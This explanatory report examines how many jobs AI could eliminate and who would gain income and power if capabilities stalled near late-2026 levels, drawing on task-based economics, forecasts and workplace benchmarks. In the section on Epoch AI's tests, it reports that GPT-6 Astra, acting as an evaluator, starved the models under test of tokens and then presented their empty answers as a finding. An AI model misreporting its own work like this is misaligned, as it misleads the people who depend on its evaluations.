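# Job losses and concentrated power if AI capabilities stall near current levels

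## What the question asks and what it assumes

A capability plateau is a lasting halt in improvements to what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. During a plateau, the systems may still get cheaper and more firms may still adopt them. Suppose capabilities stalled at about their late-2026 level. How many jobs would AI still eliminate? Who would gain the income and power that workers lost? And what should people who work on AI safety and governance prioritize?

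This question is separate from the older argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. That argument is about whether anyone can build such a thing and whether people could keep control of it. Job loss requires much less. An employer only needs a machine that does some paid task well enough and cheaply enough, and plenty of machines with no intelligence have done that. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply once the mechanized loom spread. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two subjects, listing loss of control under malfunctions and labor market impacts under systemic risks.

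Power may also become concentrated without superintelligence. When a machine does work that people used to be paid for, some of their pay can go to the machine's owner. People whose work is less needed also have less bargaining power with employers, and perhaps with governments. None of this requires an AI system to have goals of its own. Widespread use of existing systems may be enough, but whether it is, and how large the effect would be, are empirical questions.

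The plateau is an assumption, not a forecast. AI advanced fast during 2026, by some measures faster than before. Assuming a halt isolates one cause of job changes, because if nothing more capable arrives, AI's effects on jobs must come from existing systems spreading and getting cheaper. A plateau would not necessarily cause the least disruption. More capable AI would let machines do more kinds of work, but it could also create more wealth and more new kinds of work for people, and which effect would be larger is part of the dispute.

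"Current levels" means roughly what AI can do as of December 2026. The strongest public models come from the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, which makes the current level somewhat imprecise. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Models now work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans, searches, operates software, and writes and runs code, alone or in a large team of copies. Agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its performance on ordinary professional work is still uneven and varies considerably with the test used, and it does not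 do most physical work.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask what a technology does to each one. It can take over a task, make a worker faster at it, or create a new one. The question "Will AI replace insurance claims handlers?" then becomes a set of smaller questions that researchers could in principle answer by measurement.

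The occupational profile *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* lists what a claims handler does: examining forms, reviewing police reports and medical bills, assessing damage, interviewing claimants and witnesses, and settling claims. A handler's 40-hour week might divide up like this. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Hours per week | Can AI do it or help with it? |
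|---|---|---|
| Examining claim forms and records for coverage | 10 | Yes |
| Reviewing police reports, medical records and bills | 8 | Yes |
| Writing to agents and claimants to correct errors | 6 | Yes |
| Inspecting damaged property | 6 | No |
| Interviewing witnesses, police and physicians | 4 | No |
| Deciding and settling disputed claims | 6 | No |

(One could argue about the interviews.)

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes the effect of AI on work with a few quantities. It first distinguishes a task, such as reviewing medical bills, from an instance of that task, such as reviewing one claimant's bills. The distinction matters because AI is adopted instance by instance. One insurer may use a model to review its files while another does the same task without one.

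Reach, written *m*, is the share of work tasks on which AI can be used, weighted by what each task pays. If all the handler's hours earn the same, reach is 24 hours out of 40, or 0.6. The calculation for a whole economy would include every job, and an hour of a surgeon's time would count for more than an hour of a clerk's because it pays more.

The diffusion share, *d*, is the fraction of the work within reach that people actually do with AI. If the insurer has connected its AI system to car claims but not yet to home claims, and car claims are half of the handler's files, then *d* is 0.5. Multiplying the two fractions gives the part of the job that is actually done with AI, which is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 12 hours' worth of work.

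The gain per task, *a*, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a task's cost without AI to its cost when AI does it or helps. If reviewing a file used to cost $20 and now costs $14, including the model's fees and any time a person spends checking, then *a* = ln(20/14), or about 0.36. Successive gains in logarithms add up, so a second cut of 30 percent, to $9.80, would bring the total to about 0.71.

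How much of the work the handler still does depends on the automation share, ψ (psi), which is the fraction of AI-performed work that AI does outright. For example, AI might now take a cracked windshield claim from form to payment without anyone reading it, but for a collision with injuries it might only draft a summary for the handler to work from. Korinek and colleagues call the first case automation and the second augmentation. If the 12 hours split evenly between the two, ψ is 0.5. AI then takes over six hours of the handler's work, and a gain of 0.36 cuts the other six to a little over four.

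Displacement is the removal of tasks from workers because machines now do them. Here it is the six automated hours, 15 percent of the job. Against it stands reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tie the idea to tasks in which labor has a comparative advantage, that is, tasks worth giving to people even when machines are available for other work. Our handler might start auditing a sample of the automatic payments, hearing appeals from claimants whom the system turned down, and looking for damage photographs that someone generated with AI. Reinstatement, ρ (rho), is the size of these new tasks as a fraction of the automated ones. If they take an hour and a half a week, ρ is 1.5/6, or 0.25, and the net loss of work is

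(1 − ρ) × ψ × *m* × *d* = 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11,

or four and a half hours out of forty.

That formula does not include the gain per task. An insurer that saves one dollar by automating a file takes as much work from the handler as one that saves fifteen, but the second has far more money left to cut premiums, pay shareholders or hire someone else.

A net loss of 11 percent of the work also doesn't mean that 11 percent of claims handlers lose their jobs. An insurer with a hundred handlers might use the spare hours to settle claims that used to sit in a queue. It might instead stop taking trainees, let wages lag, or lay people off. It has the same options for the time that augmentation saves. The new tasks may also go to someone else, such as a data analyst in another city who audits automated payments. Korinek and colleagues assume that new tasks arise within the broad group of cognitive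 occupations and that workers fill them at once, which is a reasonable simplification in a model but rather optimistic about any particular handler.

In this vocabulary a plateau holds reach more or less still and leaves the diffusion share free to climb. If the insurer in the example extended its existing system to home claims, *d* would go from 0.5 to 1 and displacement would double, from six hours to twelve, without any improvement in the AI. ("More or less" because cheaper models and better connecting software could still make some further tasks practical.)

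### Three camps

Tawil sorts the prominent views on AI and jobs into three camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The patient expect displacement to take several decades or longer. The excited think AI will create more opportunities for human labor than it removes.

| Camp | Some members | When will AI do many work tasks reliably? | How fast will it spread? | How strong is job creation? |
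|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Anton Korinek | Within 5–10 years | Fast, because employers will prefer it | Weak |
| Patient | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu | In more than 10 years | Slowly, because firms must reorganize | Moderate |
| Excited | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor | Views vary | Views vary | Strong |

Amodei runs Anthropic, Altman runs OpenAI, and Andreessen and Tan are venture capitalists. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, and Korinek, Acemoglu and Autor are economists. Korinek is also the lead author of the scenario paper that contains the definitions above. That paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so his placement in a camp is only approximate.

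Tawil treats capability and diffusion as a single dispute. A plateau pulls them apart, and it does something different to each camp.

People alarmed about AI job losses start from the prediction that within a decade or sooner AI will handle the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions. A plateau would remove that premise, because tasks AI can't do now would stay out of its reach. Korinek's best-known warning, that labor might become optional, is explicitly about what follows "if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds". The rest of the alarmed argument still applies to whatever portion of white-collar work the systems of 2026 already cover. Employers may still adopt AI quickly for that work, and new jobs may still fail to make up for old ones.

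The patient camp points to three gaps: AI cannot do many long and complex tasks, it is not reliable enough on the ones it can do, and organizations are slow to rebuild themselves around it. Assuming a plateau concedes the first point and makes that gap permanent at its December 2026 size, which is presumably smaller than when Tawil wrote in April. The other two points are still open to dispute.

The excited camp is harder to place because its members have always disagreed about AI capability. Tawil divides them into market optimists such as Andreessen, who trust markets to deliver more jobs without new policy, and conditional optimists such as Autor, who calls his own hopeful case "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". A plateau somewhat weakens the market optimists' case, since some of them count on much more capable AI to produce the boom that pays for new jobs. It helps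 the conditional optimists, because the standard objection to predictions of new jobs is that AI will soon do those too. Tawil notes that the excited camp's arguments weaken if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. If capabilities stop advancing, new tasks that AI can't do today are fairly safe from automation.

### What people would still disagree about

Even with capability taken as given, an alarmed, a patient and an excited economist would disagree about how soon the insurer connects its systems to the home claims. The patient economist would point to incompatible databases, unresolved liability questions and licensing rules. The alarmed one would point to new competitors that use AI from the start and employ hardly any claims handlers.

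They would disagree about how much checking the model's work needs. Tawil, setting out the patient view, observes that even if a model gets 99 files in 100 right, someone may still have to check all 100, because nobody knows in advance which one is wrong. If so, the gain per task is small and the automation share stays low. How much checking an insurer needs depends on what a mistake costs, and wrongly denying an injury claim costs more than wrongly paying for a windshield.

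Another argument is about whether a job's tasks can be separated. Tawil gives the example of a financial manager who could have AI build a financial model and keep the investment decision, but who may want to work through the model to understand its assumptions. If many jobs are like that, firms have reason to redeploy people instead of laying them off. If costs do fall, the economists would disagree about where the savings go. The alarmed expect companies to spend much of them on further automation, while the excited expect people to spend them on things like construction, hospitality and therapy, which employ other people. A plateau seems to favor the excited slightly, since there would be less new automation to buy, though a firm could spend heavily just on installing what already exists.

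Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, a plateau would settle most of the dispute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and reached the opposite conclusion. They asked economists, AI experts, practiced forecasters and members of the public to predict economic outcomes, both overall and if AI made slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. They also asked how likely each pace was, and used the answers to split the variation in the forecasts by source. For economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), disagreement about what a given level of AI would do made up about 40 percent of the total variance, while disagreement about which level would arrive made up 0.2 percent. Nearly all of the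 remainder was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

The real contrast is probably less stark, because Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. Economists differ widely on the odds of slow progress, with a quarter putting them at 17 percent or less and another quarter at 60 percent or more, so some disagreement about capability is counted as disagreement about economics. Also, none of the three scenarios is a plateau. Still, the gap between 40 and 0.2 seems too wide for the merger alone to explain, which suggests that economists who agreed completely about what AI can do would still disagree about its effect on work.

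## What would stop and what would continue if AI capabilities stalled

A stall in AI capabilities doesn't determine what else stops. Developers might stop training models altogether. They might run out of new training methods but keep using the existing ones on new data. Or the best systems might stop improving while smaller models, chips and office software keep getting better. An insurer deciding whether to automate its home claims would face a rather different decision in each case.

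### Three kinds of stall

In a model freeze, nobody trains anything new, so the models of December 2026 are the last ones. Firms could still write better instructions for the models, connect them to more databases, and have a second copy check the work of the first. These changes would let the models do a few more tasks. The cost of running a model would fall as chips and serving software improved. But a good part of past price cuts came from training small new models to match large old ones, which a model freeze would prevent.

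In a method freeze, developers have no new training methods but keep applying the existing ones to new data, such as recordings of how claims handlers do their work. People who talk about AI progress stalling often mean a method freeze, but it isn't strictly a plateau, because the range of work AI can do would grow whenever a developer trained a model on another kind of work.

A capability ceiling is closest to what people usually mean by a plateau. The best systems never become more capable, but cheaper models catch up with them, all models run faster, and the software that connects them to the rest of the office improves.

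| Kind of stall | Reach | Price of a given piece of work | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model freeze | Grows slightly, through better instructions and connecting software | Falls slowly, with chips and serving software | Fixed for a single attempt, though extra checking helps |
| Method freeze | Grows task by task, wherever someone collects the data | Falls, partly through small models trained for one job | Improves on tasks in the new data, less elsewhere |
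| Capability ceiling | Nearly fixed, though some tasks become cheap enough to be worth doing with AI | Falls furthest | Fixed for a single attempt by the best systems, but repeated attempts and checks get cheap |

Small differences in reliability matter because errors compound. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps and the system gets each one right 99 percent of the time. It would complete the claim without a mistake about 82 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 98 percent. These numbers are invented, and they assume that errors are independent and nobody catches them. In a method freeze, a developer could get that improvement by training on insurance claims, but under a ceiling the insurer would have to get it by checking the system's work. Checking with cheap models costs little, but a second copy of the same model may well miss the same errors.

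How far prices would fall is hard to estimate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, but it does not estimate the price customers pay. Both estimates predate the models of late 2026. They also come from a period when the frontier was advancing, and companies cut the prices of old models partly because better ones arrive. Extending either rate very far into a plateau would therefore be risky.

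The gap between the leading models and open-weight ones would also depend on the kind of stall. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Under a ceiling that applied to everyone, open-weight models would probably catch up within months or a few years. Anyone could then download a model about as good as any other, which would limit what the leading companies could charge. A model freeze would make the gap permanent. In a method freeze, the gap might widen if the leading companies bought workplace data that makers of open-weight models couldn't afford.

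### Could existing methods automate office work?

The best-known argument about a stall concerns a method freeze. Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made it in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bricken expected AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stopped completely and developers had to spoon-feed the model every task. Douglas agreed, saying that existing algorithms were sufficient if developers could get enough of the right kinds of data.

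They had in mind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. This suits programming, because a test can show whether code works. For office work, somebody first has to build a realistic copy of the workplace, along with tasks and a way to score them.

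Douglas thought companies would do this because salaries are far larger than the cost. In an invented example, an occupation employs 100,000 people at $60,000 each, which costs employers $6 billion a year. If a developer spent $100 million on data and its model took over 5 percent of the work, employers would save $300 million a year, before the cost of running the model.

Patel (2025) replied in an essay the following month. He guessed that if progress totally stalled, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away. His evidence was mostly personal. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, for jobs like cleaning up transcripts and picking clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor also starts out imperfect but notices what went wrong and improves over months, whereas a model's adjustments to his taste vanished when the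 session ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. He thought more data would change little unless models could learn on the job.

In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and that nobody will build a separate training pipeline for every small job in every laboratory. If identifying the dots takes one person two hours a week at $30 an hour, the work costs about $3,000 a year, which is too little to pay for much of a pipeline.

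Douglas and Patel could both be right about the arithmetic. They disagree about how much office work consists of tasks that thousands of people do in roughly the same way, and how much depends on knowledge that exists only in one firm.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, commented on Patel's essay that he also doubted massive white-collar automation would come without further AI progress. But he rejected the idea that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that current models do the same thing less efficiently and are worse at judging their own work. He thought fairly simple extra training would probably fix Patel's podcast tools. He saw a different obstacle for most useful tasks: on software projects, models of the time couldn't match what a person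 did in three hours, usually because they were confused or poor at carrying out a plan.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed more flatly. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that models stuck at about their existing level, without on-the-job learning, would still have a transformational impact because people would build new ways of working based on what the models could do instead of waiting for them to fit a human's job. He also said that employers and schools spend years training a person, while hardly anyone puts comparable effort into adapting a model to one job. Such limited effort makes sense when a better model may make the work of adapting the current one pointless within a few months, but that work would keep its value for longer if progress stalled.

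This last argument seems the best objection to Patel, and it is specific to a stall. His evidence shows what a busy podcaster could get out of a model in a hundred hours, not what an industry could get out of it in ten years. The argument does require some way of adapting the model, which under a strict model freeze would be limited to instructions, notes and surrounding software. Part of the disagreement is about the word "transformational". Mowshowitz conceded that nobody agrees on what it means, and losing anything close to 25 percent of white-collar jobs would be an enormous change by most standards.

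### What has changed since mid-2025

All five were discussing models that are now well out of date. AI capabilities have since changed most in software. Greenblatt had seen models fail at three hours of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed about half the time on some software engineering (SWE) tasks that take a person years. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas.

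Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs, has progressed more slowly. Douglas and Bricken had expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an agent to do their taxes. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes by 2028. In June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked why computer use still trailed programming when it is just as easy to check whether an agent has placed an order. He answered that training needs thousands of attempts at an identical task that can be reset. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. The developer therefore has to build replicas of the shop, the email program and everything else, which takes a great deal of labor.

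That somewhat supports Douglas and Bricken's argument, because the obstacle is then expense, and companies are now paying. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that produces training data and practice environments at about $10 billion. A firm might hire an expert in cross-border company buyouts to design a simulated deal, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, then sell it to AI developers. AI agents can increasingly help build such simulations. Patel replied that some work has no usable replica. Nobody can rerun a court case or the first five years of a business a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

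Learning on the job remains unsolved. Patel's example of what existed in June 2026 was Cursor's code-completion model, which updates itself from more than 400 million requests a day. It learns which suggestions programmers accept overall, but not how each user's firm works. Researchers were also trying on-policy self-distillation. This technique trains a model to make the same predictions without the useful context it built up over a long session, so that the lesson lasts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning on the job may be closer than people assume. A plateau at the late-2026 level would rule it out, however close it was, because human-like learning of this kind would itself be a large gain in capability.

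By August 2026, many systems kept written notes between sessions. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, still thought that models limited to such notes couldn't do whole jobs as competently as people. In November, Patel (2026) said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away. But eleven days later, Patel (2026) held to his view about jobs in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calling it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He said it could solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics and still couldn't be his video editor.

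The two positions are consistent, because the new forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, which a plateau rules out. The 25 percent figure, however, was a guess about the models of June 2025 and shouldn't be applied to models that can do so much more programming.

Patel has called it "cope" to blame slow AI adoption on the time technology takes to spread. He argues that firms routinely hire skilled immigrants without decades of delay, and would adopt AI as readily if it could do the work. If he is right, much of the work that AI appears able to do is beyond its current abilities, and the diffusion share would rise less during a plateau than an economist who expects adoption to catch up over time would predict.

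### How a stall could come about

AI capabilities could stall for technical reasons. Patel estimates that models need about a million times as much data as people do to learn something in training. If nobody fixes that, progress could gradually stop as developers run out of kinds of work they can simulate. This would resemble a method freeze with diminishing returns, followed by a ceiling. Adoption would continue, and might speed up once firms stopped waiting for the next model before committing to one.

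A shortage of computing power or energy would be less selective. On a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Epoch researcher Yafah Edelman expected the computation used for the largest training runs to grow more slowly, by 2.5 to 3 times a year instead of about 5. Data centers take a long time to build, and developers can't keep making training runs longer. Patel argued that the rapid growth of recent years can't last beyond this decade because there are limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that anyone will spend on training.

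It's less clear that slower growth in compute would stop progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that developing most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations of training each, less than public estimates have typically assumed. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a severe shortage would slow the search for better algorithms too.

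It would also hurt users, since developers train and run models on much the same chips. Serving customers takes around 30 to 50 percent of a leading developer's computing power, according to Patel, so a company that gave up training and research could serve roughly two to three times as much work with its existing machines. That would help, but only as a one-time gain. If electricity were the bottleneck, the price of using AI could rise while firms were trying to adopt it.

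An investment collapse would probably slow diffusion the most at first. Developers would lose funding for training, data center projects would stop, and companies that had been selling access below cost would have to raise prices. Their customers might be cutting budgets in the same downturn. But chips keep working after their owner goes bankrupt, and a buyer who got them cheaply could rent them out cheaply. Open-weight models would also remain available whichever companies failed. Adoption would likely be delayed by some years and then proceed at lower prices, though the length of the delay would depend on how much the collapse damaged the rest of the economy.

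The fourth route is a deliberate slowdown, which became a mainstream proposal in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for AI companies to pace the frontier. His principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and safety methods catch up.

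A pause on training need not restrict the use of existing models, and it would free computing power for running them. Its effects would depend heavily on its wording. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore let developers keep training models for one office task after another, roughly as Douglas and Bricken imagined. A slowdown meant to stop superintelligence might do little to slow the automation of clerical work. It would also have to last indefinitely to count as a plateau, and Pachocki and Christiano both describe conditions for going further.

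### How likely a stall is

Recent evidence mostly suggests that AI capabilities are not stalling. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

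The jump may be partly a catch-up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce the same bend in the graph without a lasting change of pace. Measures of what finished models can do also show no matching break in 2026. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use the additional text they generate while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

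METR gathered more direct evidence during three months inside Anthropic. Patel reports that progress there on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

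Many forecasters moved their dates after reading it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. All of its authors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, debated Ege Erdil, a more skeptical researcher, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode introduced by Patel (2026).

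| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | 1 in 3 chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 |
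| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | About 20% chance of the same intelligence explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

Several of these forecasts rely on the same redacted assessment, so they are less independent than they look in a table. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, gives a social reason for caution in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). He thinks the competitive culture around the leading companies in San Francisco amplifies every warning, and recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted.

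The best recent case for a slowdown comes from examining companies individually. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist examined a combined index of benchmark scores after METR's assessment appeared. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI were speeding up its own development in a compounding way, we would expect the frontier to accelerate repeatedly. Instead, the index seems to show each company getting a single boost, perhaps from the same technique at different times. With limits on computing power after 2030 as well, progress could slow considerably once the boost runs out.

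AI progress could slow a lot without stopping. A single boost leaves both companies improving about twice as fast as before, and if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the most likely alternative is ordinary, continued progress. Even Erdil, the most cautious forecaster in the table, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

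## How much work current systems can do

If AI progress stopped, AI's further effect on jobs would depend first on reach, the share of paid work on which people can use AI. The claims handler's reach of 0.6 was invented. Estimates for the real economy differ by a factor of three or more, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Way of measuring | A task counts if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
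| Expert ratings | Raters think AI could save a lot of time on it | Nobody has tried most of the tasks |
| Observed use | People already use AI for it at work | Misses tasks that nobody has got around to |
| Complete projects | A client would accept what AI produced alone | Ignores work that AI can only help with |
| Cost comparison | AI does it for less than the worker costs | Prices go out of date quickly |

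### Ratings and observed use

The best-known ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who released a first version in 2023. For each task in official lists of what US occupations do, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They gave a separate rating to tasks that would also need new software built around the model. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, the 2023 version found that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80 percent of US workers, and at least half for about 19 percent.

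Those ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because the raters had early GPT-4 in mind and were guessing about software that didn't exist yet. Lee (2026), in *Position*, calls what they rated potential exposure, as opposed to realized exposure. A firm may leave a feasible task to people because its data are disorganized, because its managers don't trust the output, or because the next person in the process needs better work than AI delivers.

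Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured realized exposure from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's model. An occupation's score is the share of its task time spent on tasks with significant work-related Claude use, with assistive use counted at half. The average across occupations is 0.14, which Korinek and colleagues use as their starting value for reach in mid-2026. Almost all of this use is in what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers, so the average within that group is about 0.22.

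As an estimate of reach, 0.14 is probably too low. It covers one company's product and leaves out tasks that AI could do but that few people have tried. It also counts assistive uses at half weight, so if every recorded use were assistive, the tasks involved would take up 28 percent of working time instead of 14. That discount makes sense for estimating automation, but Korinek and colleagues apply a separate automation share afterwards, so they discount assistance twice. One error pushes the estimate up, since using Claude for a task doesn't prove that it helped.

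### Tests on complete projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI set a much stricter test. Their Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web development. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Scale AI reports a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client asked for. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version.

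When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (An earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the run, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (2026).) The agents had generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

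These scores are already old. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on AutomationBench, which it lists among its tests of professional work. Fable 5 scored 17.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent. AutomationBench scores can't be converted into RLI scores, but the best models of December would presumably score well above 16 percent on the RLI.

Models score far higher on OpenAI's GDPval test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on real requests. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn written steps and screenshots into a formatted guide for handling reservations. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing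 which is which. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of these comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 percent.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85 percent of GDPval tasks but delivered acceptable work on 6 percent of RLI projects. The gap is partly due to the kind of work, since GDPval tasks mostly end in a document or spreadsheet, while many RLI projects need three-dimensional models, animation or sound. The concierge's task also comes with nearly everything needed to do it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged the tasks in both tests to be so self-contained that even a high score would not imply that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end.

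Developers may also have improved their models on the public GDPval tasks in particular. Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, extended the benchmark with new tasks. Fable 5 scored 78.6 percent on the original and 65.3 percent on Mercor's version, and the other four leading models' scores fell by 23 to 27 points. Mercor's tasks may simply be harder, and the company has an interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. But if even half of that drop occurred because the tasks were unfamiliar, I-grade results on familiar tasks are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones.

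How hard a test looks depends heavily on who picks the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, around fields where they expect the best models to earn the most money, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The top model scored 12 percent. They deliberately left out insurance, so the benchmark doesn't show how well models can do a claims handler's job.

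### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, so the tasks were realistic. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

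The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because the criteria a model meets may be the easy ones and a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating so small a token budget that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The exception was a basic charting task, which Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time, so Epoch dropped it from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

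In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two that score highest on Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Epoch is one small research organization with demanding standards, and many workplaces accept lower-quality work. A new employee would also get comments on a first draft, but the models didn't. The result is therefore better evidence of how much supervision AI needs than of how much work it can help with.

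### From a task to a job

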